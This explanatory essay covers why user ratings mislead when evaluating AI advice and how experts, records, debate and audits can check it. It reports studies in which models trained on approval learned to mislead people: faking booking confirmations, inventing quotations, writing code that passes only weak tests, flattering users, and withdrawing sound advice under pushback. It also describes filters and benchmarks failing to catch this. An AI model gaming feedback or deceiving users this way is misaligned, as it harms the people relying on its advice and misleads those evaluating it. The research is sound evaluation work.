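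A developer would have trouble noticing this. If 2% of users raised their ratings from one star to five, the average would rise by only 0.08 stars, which would look like a small improvement. Models that had learned harmful behaviour also often scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users showed no difference, probably because the test questions contained nothing that would identify a vulnerable user.

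### How the attempted fixes fared

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. It had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer could have wrongly concluded the problem was solved.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the false confirmations, but the model being trained then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to recognise as harmful. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, but the model could still learn harmful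 behaviour from the borderline ones that remained, because training still rewarded whatever the filter missed.

One objection is that all of these ratings came from simulated users, and the researchers wrote the instructions that determined what those users would like. The researchers also concede that the setting in which the assistant gave advice on an action was unrealistic. They reply that the result would hold even if only a small minority of real users gave such feedback. Some people like to hear that they are right, some rate an answer before its harm appears, some cannot see what the assistant did, and a few may want the model to misbehave. The researchers add that running the loop on real people would be expensive, and unethical in settings such as drug use.

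The reply is strongest for booking, where nobody can see the error message, so the result doesn't depend on users being gullible. It is weaker for therapy talk. The simulated 2% reliably rewarded encouragement, but real users in distress are inconsistent and seldom press either button, so the signal that identifies them might be too faint to learn from. Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly, so the result was not limited to one small model. But the Llama 3 and Gemma-2 models date from 2024, and current assistants are far more capable. A more capable model might be less affected by such training, or better at identifying which users it can please.

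### Teaching a model to convince

A few weeks earlier, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had published a study with real people, though they were annotators instead of users. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* tested whether training a model on approval makes its wrong answers harder to spot. In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Both tasks had known correct answers.

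The researchers trained the models on three rewards. For the reading task, they used one reward model based on earlier human judgments of similar arguments and another based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares models. For programming, the model earned the reward if its program passed two very simple tests, because the researchers had noticed that people usually check programs that way.

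They then recruited 35 people for the reading task and 10 students with programming experience for the programming task. Each person had three minutes to decide whether an answer to a reading question was correct, or ten minutes for a program, and earned more for being right. Participants did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
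|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier judgments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right. It made people more likely to approve of the answers, mainly because they accepted more of the wrong ones. On the reading task, the trained models invented statistics and quotations that looked more relevant than those the untrained models invented. In programming, they wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the few tests an evaluator was likely to try. One such program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

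Later work has weakened this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (who had co-led the study of simulated users) re-examined the code. They don't dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, but they argue that this experiment exaggerated it. During training, the software cut off most of each passage, and in 86% to 88% of examples the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage. Because the model usually lacked the information to answer correctly and wasn't penalized for wrong answers, it could improve only by sounding better. In the re-run, it chose the same letter about 98% of the time and argued for it.

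Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, supplying the full passages and using a newer model, Llama 3.1, which reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not ask people to judge the new answers, so the answers may have become both more accurate and more persuasive when wrong. They also found shortened texts in about a third of cases in the programming task, but said they would be somewhat surprised if the shortening explained most of the effect there.

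Members of the original team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said that shortened inputs are common outside the richest companies, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source. The first point does not show that the study tested standard practice, since a careful developer would make sure the model could see the text it was answering questions about. The second is more persuasive for advice, because often, as with the flood question, neither the assistant nor the rater has read the relevant document. Together, the two sets of results suggest that training on approval produces better answers when the model has the facts and the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones, and more convincing answers when neither is true.

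### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o is the best-known case involving real users. The company finished releasing an update on Friday 25 April 2025 and found by Sunday that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A second, published on 2 May, explained in more detail how the problem arose.

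The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a change in how memory was used, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings had probably contributed because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

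Adding a thumbs reward with a modest weight can change which answer training favors. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than an agreeable one, and the thumbs reward scores the agreeable one 0.4 higher. If the thumbs reward has 30% of the weight, the candid answer's combined score is higher by 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.02. At 40%, its score is 0.04 lower, and training starts to favor the agreeable answer.

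The same preference then affected the decision to release the model. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

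The A/B test could not independently check the training. If people give a thumbs up to flattery, a model trained on those ratings will flatter them, and a test that counts the ratings will show an improvement. Ratings did not fail completely, since OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it was monitoring over the weekend when it recognised the problem. By Sunday, users could see how the assistant behaved across many conversations and discuss it with each other, whereas test users had rated one answer at a time.

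OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some volunteers try new models early. It also committed to treating problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. This last change matters most for the use of ratings, because it means that good scores from users are no longer enough to approve a model. In its first account, OpenAI also promised to revise how it uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That should help where people come to regret flattery, but not where they never find out that the advice was wrong.

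### Thumbs as a secondary signal

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Meta, describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. These characters are for entertainment and social chat, not advice, and Meta's aim was to increase engagement. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared answers. The team also trained models to predict what users would do, such as giving a thumbs up or continuing the conversation.

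The team concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- Users often gave no thumbs up when the assistant asked a clarifying question, but did when it gave a concrete answer. The prediction therefore favoured long answers over questions.
- Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when people say thank you and good night. The prediction therefore favoured flattery.
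- The balance of positive and negative reactions differed between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images. A model could predict the thumb by recognising the kind of conversation, without judging the answer.
- The predictions depended too much on how satisfied the user already seemed before the answer.

The first of these would be especially harmful in an assistant that gives advice. The best reply to the flood question is "Which insurer are you with, and can you paste in the exclusions?", but few householders would give it a thumbs-up.

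Nie and colleagues now use the predictions only as additional scores when choosing which sample answers to train on, which limits the search to a small number of samples. This is more cautious than the approach of Han and colleagues, also at Meta, who a year earlier had trained a model directly on the chance of receiving a heart.

Even the annotators' preferences became a poor guide when the team optimized for them too heavily. A reward model trained on conversations with the public scored version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored version 12 higher in only 43.7%. In a live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. The team then adopted a rule that a new version should win no more than 65% of comparisons on its reward models, and ideally about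 60%, because a higher win rate is more likely to mean that training has exploited a flaw in the reward model. Later versions raised engagement again.

The disagreement between the two reward models was a useful warning because they were trained on different conversations, so a flaw in one was less likely to appear in the other. But the live test measured only whether people used the product more, so the team would have counted version 12 as a success even if it had raised engagement by telling users what they wanted to hear.

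### Choosing models by public vote

Ratings can have the same effect without any training if developers use them to choose which model to release, or customers use them to choose which to adopt. The best-known public ranking is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the votes to calculate a score for each model. Its formula is like the one given earlier for a rater's choice between two episodes, with the models' scores in place of expected returns.

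The votes come from a great many people asking their own questions, and hiding the models' names prevents voters from favouring a brand. But Wen and colleagues point out that the voters are often anonymous and untrained and may spend only a minute on a comparison, while companies use the results to evaluate, train and advertise their models.

Presentation also influences the votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who worked on the site, measured this in *Does Style Matter?* (2024). They added a term to the formula for differences in style:

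P(A beats B) = σ(score of A − score of B + γ × difference in style)

The style features were answer length and the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. The γ for each, estimated from all the votes together, measures how much that feature helps an answer win. Length mattered far more than the others. With style held equal, some small models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers, such as GPT-4o mini, fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose.

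This correction can unfairly lower the scores of answers that are longer because they are more complete. It also covers only features that a program can count. Nie and colleagues made a similar adjustment by discarding pairs of answers that differed too much in length or number of emojis, but emoji use still rose sharply in versions 11 and 12. They later found that the number of emojis could grow during training even when emojis were hidden from the reward model, because the model being trained copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

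Developers can also search for a high score by entering many versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few companies could test several versions privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. It counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before the release of Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the same ranking, and the site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. Whoever is right about the details, the best of several scores with random errors will tend to be too high. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

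New votes on the winning version would remove those 20 points, which came from luck, but not an advantage that came from pleasing voters. In April 2025, Meta advertised a second-place score for Llama 4 Maverick that belonged to an experimental version it had optimised for conversation. TechCrunch reported that the version the public could download later entered the ranking in 32nd place. The votes for the experimental version were genuine, and more of them would have confirmed that people liked it. The operators responded by tightening their rules on which versions companies may submit, so the ranking describes the model people actually get. Neither those rules nor the correction for style helps with a false answer that voters believe, because the site records which answer people preferred, not whether it was true.

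## Checking advice against experts, records and outcomes

To check whether a popular answer is true, a developer needs something that the people who voted for it lacked, such as an opposing argument, an expert, a document, or a measurement of what people did after taking the advice. All of these take more effort to get than a rating, and none of them works for every question.

### Giving the rater more to go on

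The smallest change is to keep the user as the judge but give them more information before they rate an answer. The developer can show them the answer's sources, another model's criticism of it, or the case for the opposite answer.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on people with no expertise in the subject. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

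By design, about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic, and only 41.3% chose the true statement at first. After the debate, 57.6% did. The researchers also tested a single AI adviser, which is all an ordinary chatbot user has. It argued for the true statement in half of the sessions and the false one in the other half. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

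The gain from debate was modest. Four in ten participants still chose the false statement after reading both sides, compared with the five in ten expected from guessing. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related question instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could be chance. Their best result with human judges, 65.3%, came from combining several people's choices in a weighted vote. Such a vote is practical for a question about supersonic aircraft but harder to arrange for one about a person's marriage. Language models were not a reliable substitute for human judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be chance.

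An opponent can help only by contributing facts that bear on the case. Return to the 1,000 householders, who give five stars to a correct answer about flood cover and one to a wrong answer, weighted by how sure they are. Suppose an opponent who has read each policy argues against every answer. Householders with flood cover remain 90% sure of a "yes". Those without it are now only 40% sure of assistant A's false "yes", and 60% sure of assistant B's true "no". The average ratings become

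A: 0.7 × 4.6 + 0.3 × 2.6 = 4.00

B: 0.7 × 4.6 + 0.3 × 3.4 = 4.24

B now leads, even though the householders without flood cover are still far from certain. But if the opponent has not read the policies, it can only make the same general argument to everyone. If this leaves every householder 60% sure that they are covered, A averages 3.40 and B 3.16, so the less accurate assistant again scores higher.

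The same weakness appears when the assistant supplies the evidence for its own answer. Wen and colleagues found that models trained on human approval invented more convincing quotations, so a quotation that appears only in the assistant's reply should not reassure anyone. It is safer to have separate software open the policy and show the page beside the answer. Householders could then read the exclusion themselves, though some would misunderstand it.

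### Expert grading

Experts can recognise errors that users miss, but paying them to read every conversation would cost too much. One solution is a rubric, a list of things that a good answer to a question should or should not contain, with points for each. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, uses rubrics that physicians wrote for specific health conversations. A language model checks each answer against the rubric, so the same rubrics can be used to test any number of assistants.

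A rubric for the flood question might give four points for saying that standard policies usually exclude floods, three for telling the householder where to look, and three for admitting that the assistant has not seen the policy. It might deduct six if the assistant says the householder is covered without having checked the policy. Assistant A would lose those six points in all 1,000 conversations, including the 700 where its guess was right. The expert can therefore mark down careless advice without reading any policies, but cannot tell which householders the advice misled.

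*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used expert rubrics to score financial advice from 20 assistants in conversations with simulated users. The best assistant, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 64.6 out of 100 and the weakest 35.4, a wide enough range to tell assistants apart. One flaw in the rubrics was that an assistant could earn credit for some criteria by meeting them in any of its replies, so a longer conversation gave it more chances. Users with an assigned personality, who tended to ask more questions, therefore produced slightly higher scores than neutral users, even though further questions sometimes made the final recommendation worse.

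Experts can also judge answers directly. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of everyday well-being advice with 210 raters whose jobs involve giving advice, including teachers, human resources staff, fitness coaches and counsellors. In the first study, 161 of them judged answers to 50 requests for help from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum about self-discipline. For each request, they saw four unlabelled answers, two from highly rated Reddit comments and one each from GPT-4o and GPT-5.

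The raters preferred both models' advice even to the top-rated comment. They also scored GPT-4o slightly above GPT-5 on almost every quality, though GPT-5 is newer and does better on general benchmarks. The exception was that GPT-5 seemed a little less eager to please.

The experts' preferences depended partly on what they were asked. In the second study, 49 raters compared edited versions of the top Reddit comments and GPT-4o's answers. Reddit comments revised by a language model came first for overall effectiveness, but GPT-4o answers revised in the same way came first when raters were asked to imagine someone following the advice for several months. A developer who asks only which answer is best may therefore choose differently from one who asks about lasting benefit.

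Experts, like users, may also be biased toward longer answers. The revised Reddit comments that ranked first for effectiveness averaged 317 words, against 113 for the originals. Another set of revisions, based on suggestions from the first study's raters, averaged 120 words and came last in both rankings. The longer versions may have been better because they covered more, and the studies cannot separate that explanation from a bias toward length.

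Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their raters were not necessarily experts in a strict sense. The raters also knew no more about the outcome than a user does at the end of a conversation. Their judgments of lasting benefit were predictions, and nobody tested them by following the advice.

### When experts don't know the person

Advice that is sound in general can be bad for the person who receives it. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how to get in shape for a big event. The assistant suggests smaller portions, regular exercise and a moderate calorie deficit. This would suit a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

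To measure the difference, the researchers asked people with professional experience in health or finance to write profiles of imaginary clients. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions that any of these clients might ask. An LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade another model's answers, then scored each answer's safety from 1 to 7. It scored each answer once for a generic user and once for each client, using that client's profile.

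The answers scored about 5, or "safe", for a generic user, but only about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable clients. They scored between 5 and 6 for clients with few problems, so judging advice for a generic user can also make it seem slightly more dangerous than it is for them.

Users can partly solve this by describing their circumstances. In a second experiment, the researchers added as many as five facts about the client to the question before the assistants answered it. Scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4, but were still about a point below those from a judge that did not see the profile. Users' choice of facts did not cause this gap, since for health questions, the five facts that users said they were most likely to disclose included, on average, 4.5 of the five that professionals considered most important.

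These figures call for caution because Kempermann and colleagues did not compare the LLM judge with human experts. The judge might have lowered its scores when a profile listed many hardships, even where the advice posed no extra danger. But the anorexia example does not depend on the judge's reliability. A doctor who saw only the question and the answer would have no reason to object.

The 17-year-old knows about the anorexia treatment but might still give a diet plan five stars. Judging the plan requires both the user's knowledge of their circumstances and the doctor's knowledge of eating disorders. Developers can combine the two if users agree to share relevant facts with an expert, but many people use a chatbot because they do not want to tell anyone else.

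### Records and rules

Some advice concerns recorded facts, which a grader can check without being an expert or knowing the person well. Bodhwani and colleagues, who found that satisfaction barely predicted success in customer service, also tested an LLM judge with access to more evidence. The judge was given the agent's messages, its actions in the company's systems, and the customer's goal. It graded whether the agent had followed policy and resolved the request.

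Of the 1,460 conversations that this judge accepted, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations. Its AUC was 0.73, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A judge that read only the messages and rated how the service felt had an AUC of 0.49. Both judges used the same language model, so the difference came from their evidence and instructions.

An AUC of 0.73 still leaves many mistakes. On the harder sample of 150 conversations that people had also rated, 30 of the 63 conversations the better-informed judge accepted had failed (47.6%), not far below the 57.3% failure rate for the whole sample. When two agents' success rates differed by less than ten percentage points, the judge preferred the worse agent in 31% of pairs. Averaging four judges did not reduce this figure, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Leaving agents with very close scores unranked cut the error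 to 14.8% of the remaining pairs.

The researchers also found signs of favouritism. Relative to other agents, Claude Opus 4.8 scored Claude agents 0.75 points higher than GPT-5.5 did on a seven-point scale. Developers that use their own model as a judge should therefore repeat the grading with another company's model.

To judge flood advice in the same way, a model would need each householder's policy and a log showing whether the assistant had opened it. The policies would reveal A's 300 wrong answers. The logs would show that the other 700 were guesses, which matters because guessing could produce more errors among householders with different policies. If a user asks whether to forgive a friend, no equivalent document exists.

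Rules can also help a judge decide whether an assistant met a user's needs. In Deng and colleagues' test, each simulated user had private notes about preferences, such as wanting a hint instead of a full solution. The judge counted a need only if the user mentioned it and the assistant had a chance to respond. It then had to find evidence in the conversation that the assistant had met the need. Under its instructions, a user's praise or decision to stop "is not proof of satisfaction". An assistant also could not earn credit by breaking a safety rule or getting the facts wrong to please the user.

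Each need earned 1 if the assistant met it, 0.5 if it partly met it, and 0 if it did not. The score was

needs score = 100 × total credit / number of needs judged

Scoring users' needs as well as the task exposed failures that a check of the task alone would miss. Of 4,594 programming conversations in which the program passed its tests, 43.8% left at least one of the user's needs partly or wholly unmet. In a travel conversation, Gemini 3.7 booked a rental car that the user had asked to keep provisional, and it received full marks for the task but none for the user's needs.

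An assistant could also earn a high needs score by giving in to the client. GPT-6 Astra recommended that a client protect an investment with a put option, a contract that gives the holder the right to sell at a fixed price. When the client objected without offering new facts, Astra withdrew the recommendation. Its score on the expert rubric fell from 64.8 to 53.4, but it received full credit for all three of the client's needs. An alternative to the put option might have been reasonable, but the judge scoring the client's needs did not check whether it was.

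Deng and colleagues therefore report task scores and needs scores separately. But the users and most of the graders were language models, and the main grader was GPT-6 Luna. GPT models took the top four places for meeting needs, which may reflect real strength or the kind of favouritism that Bodhwani and colleagues found.

### What people decide and what happens to them

All these checks examine the conversation, but a correct answer does little good if the user misunderstands it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models helped people make medical decisions. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom descriptions of patients with everyday symptoms and asked them to imagine being the patient. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from caring for themselves at home to calling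 an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice.

Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios. Four others had listed the relevant conditions without seeing their colleagues' answers. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. They also had each model answer the full scenarios on its own.

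| | Models alone, on average | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

Most people without a chatbot used a search engine or a trusted website. The group without a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as the group with one, and had 76% higher odds of naming a relevant condition. An evaluator who looked only at the models' own answers would have expected the chatbots to help.

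In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases when people described the symptoms in their own words. Users gave incomplete information at the start of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, and added to it later in only seven of those 16. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

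Users then had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions users listed in their final answers, 39% were relevant, so users were only slightly better than the models at separating good suggestions from bad ones.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients, who named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients' results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. These findings are a reason for caution about any evaluation with simulated users, including Deng and colleagues' test, though simulations may work better in other fields.

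The models date from 2024, and current assistants are far more capable. The researchers expected newer models to do better on medical tests but were unsure whether people would make better decisions with them. Better questions from the model might prevent some of the failures. The participants were also healthy people reading about symptoms. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and leave out something important.

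### Cost, delay and ethics

Studies of decisions can be fairly cheap and quick. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, and collected their data in under two months. That excludes the time of the researchers and the seven doctors, which probably cost much more. The study was affordable because the doctors had agreed on the right answers in advance and the researchers didn't have to wait for patients to recover.

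Following real patients would show whether the advice affected their health, but it would take longer and could endanger them. It would be wrong to test unproven advice on someone with a possible brain haemorrhage. Bean and colleagues used written scenarios for this reason, and recommend more realistic tests only after a model has succeeded on them. In lower-risk areas, researchers can follow real people, as the UK AI Security Institute's trial did for well-being, or show raters simulated results.

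For many decisions, developers can check whether advice worked before the final outcome is known. A developer could randomly assign householders to two assistants, then check after three months whether those who started without flood cover knew that they had lacked it and whether they had bought any. This would be much quicker than waiting for floods. Some householders might knowingly decide against cover, so a low purchase rate alone would not prove that the advice was bad.

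Such a trial would be defensible only if the developer did not already know which assistant was better and told every participant the truth about their policy at the end. A developer who knows that assistant A answers "yes" without checking has no good reason to give it to another thousand people.

### Which questions to ask the user

Because each method has different strengths, a developer can divide an evaluation into separate questions and put each to whoever can answer it.

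| Question | Who or what can answer it | When and how |
|---|---|---|
| What did the user want? | The user | Ask before the first answer |
| Did the answer address it? | The user | Ask at the end, showing what the user first wrote |
| Was the answer clear? | The user, with a check of understanding | Ask what the user now plans to do and why |
| Did the assistant treat the user well? | The user | Ask at the end |
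| Were the facts right? | The policy, a test result or another record | Have someone other than the user compare it with the answer |
| Was the advice safe for this user? | An expert who knows the user's circumstances | Use facts that the user agrees to share |
| Did it help? | Users and a comparison group | Follow both groups for weeks or months |

Experts cannot replace users on questions about what users want. Kumar and colleagues asked 148 students which kind of chatbot they would choose for personal advice. Many preferred a warm companion or an ordinary chatbot to a structured coach, and preferences varied with the students' trust in AI and their well-being.

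A user's judgment of whether an answer is clear is useful but incomplete, because someone may find an answer perfectly clear and still misunderstand it. Asking users what they plan to do would reveal such misunderstandings, as when a patient intends to wait until Monday after the assistant recommended an ambulance. In a live product, the assistant would need to correct that patient immediately.

A pleased user may rate everything highly, as Bodhwani and colleagues' panel tended to do, so separate questions will not always produce independent answers. This is another reason not to ask users whether the facts were right when someone else can check them.

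### Auditing the flood advice

An audit is a check of a random sample of conversations against a reliable record. Suppose a developer selects 100 of the 1,000 conversations with assistant A, obtains the householders' policies and has someone read them. In 30 cases the policy contradicts the assistant, so the estimated accuracy is 70%. The usual 95% interval for a proportion p from n cases is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

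With p = 0.7 and n = 100, the margin is about 0.09, so A's accuracy is probably between 61% and 79%.

The developer also checks 100 conversations with assistant B and finds no errors. B may still make some, but the developer can be reasonably confident that it is wrong in no more than about 3% of cases. If its true error rate were e, the chance of finding no errors in 100 conversations would be (1 − e)^100, which falls to 5% when e is about 3%.

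Across a thousand ratings each, assistant A averaged 4.60 stars and B averaged 4.12. In the audit, which covered a tenth as many cases, B came out ahead by a margin far too large to be due to chance. If reading a policy takes ten minutes, checking all 200 takes about 33 hours.

The sample has to be random. A developer who checked only conversations with complaints would miss A's satisfied but uninsured users. Householders must also agree to share their policies, and those who refuse may differ from those who agree. Suppose only 60 of A's 100 householders agree, and 18 of those 60 (still 30%) had a wrong answer. The true figure for all 100 could be anywhere from 18%, if everyone who refused had a right answer, to 58%, if they all had wrong ones. Even 18% would make A much worse than B, provided that nearly all of B's householders took part.

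Small audits are less useful for comparing assistants with similar accuracy. If one assistant is right 70% of the time and another 75%, a developer would need to check about 1,250 conversations with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Small audits also miss rare dangers. If one answer in 1,000 is disastrous, an audit of 100 answers will include no disastrous ones about 90% of the time. To find rare dangers, the developer needs to search for them deliberately and keep that search separate from the random sample used to estimate accuracy.

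### Using an audit to correct ratings

The developer can also use the audited cases to estimate how far the ratings are from the truth on average, and adjust the rest:

corrected average = average of all ratings + average of (checked value − rating) in the audit

As before, a right answer is worth five stars and a wrong one is worth one. Householders rated every "yes" from A 4.6, so the ratings were 0.4 too low in the 70 audited cases where A was right and 3.6 too high in the 30 where it was wrong. The correction is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 3.6 = −0.80, which lowers A's average from 4.60 to its true value of 3.80. If B's sample contains 70 people it told "yes" and 30 it told "no", the correction is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.88, which raises B's average from 4.12 to its true value of 5.00.

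In A's case, though, the 900 unaudited ratings added nothing. Every user gave the same rating whether the answer was right or wrong, so the developer would get the same 3.80 from the audited cases alone, with the same margin of error of about 0.36 stars.

Ratings can make an estimate more precise when they are higher for better answers from the same assistant. A more general version of the formula gives them a weight, λ:

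corrected average = average checked value in the audit + λ × (average rating of everyone − average rating in the audit)

If the audited users happened to give lower ratings than everyone else, they may also have received worse answers than usual. The second term adjusts for that. Setting λ to 1 gives the earlier formula. When ratings predict quality poorly, λ should be close to zero, because otherwise the ratings add more random error than they remove.

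With the best choice of λ and many more ratings than audits, the variance of the estimate is about (1 − ρ²) times the variance from the audits alone, where ρ is the correlation between ratings and checked values. If ρ is 0.9, 100 audits plus the ratings are as informative as about 530 audits alone. If ρ is 0.15, they are as informative as about 102, which would hardly justify collecting ratings for this purpose.

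A correction can fail when a developer applies it to a different assistant. Ratings of A were 0.80 stars too high on average. If the developer assumed that B's ratings had the same error, B's corrected average would be 4.12 − 0.80 = 3.32, when its answers were worth 5.00. The assistants would still be in the wrong order. A correction can also become outdated for the same assistant if training changes how it answers or if a different group of people begins to use it.

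Bodhwani and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to improve their LLM judge by adjusting for customer type. The adjustment raised the correlation between the judge's ranking of agents and the agents' actual success from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data they used to make it, but the correlation was only 0.68 on customer types they had left out. They recommend using a cheap score for routine checks and auditing again when the judge or the range of agents changes, or when the agents being compared are nearly equal.

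Even a well-made correction applies only to the average. The audit identifies 30 householders whom A misinformed, and the developer can tell them to look into separate flood cover. A also misinformed about 270 others, but their ratings are the same as everyone else's, so the developer would have to read the remaining 900 policies to find them.
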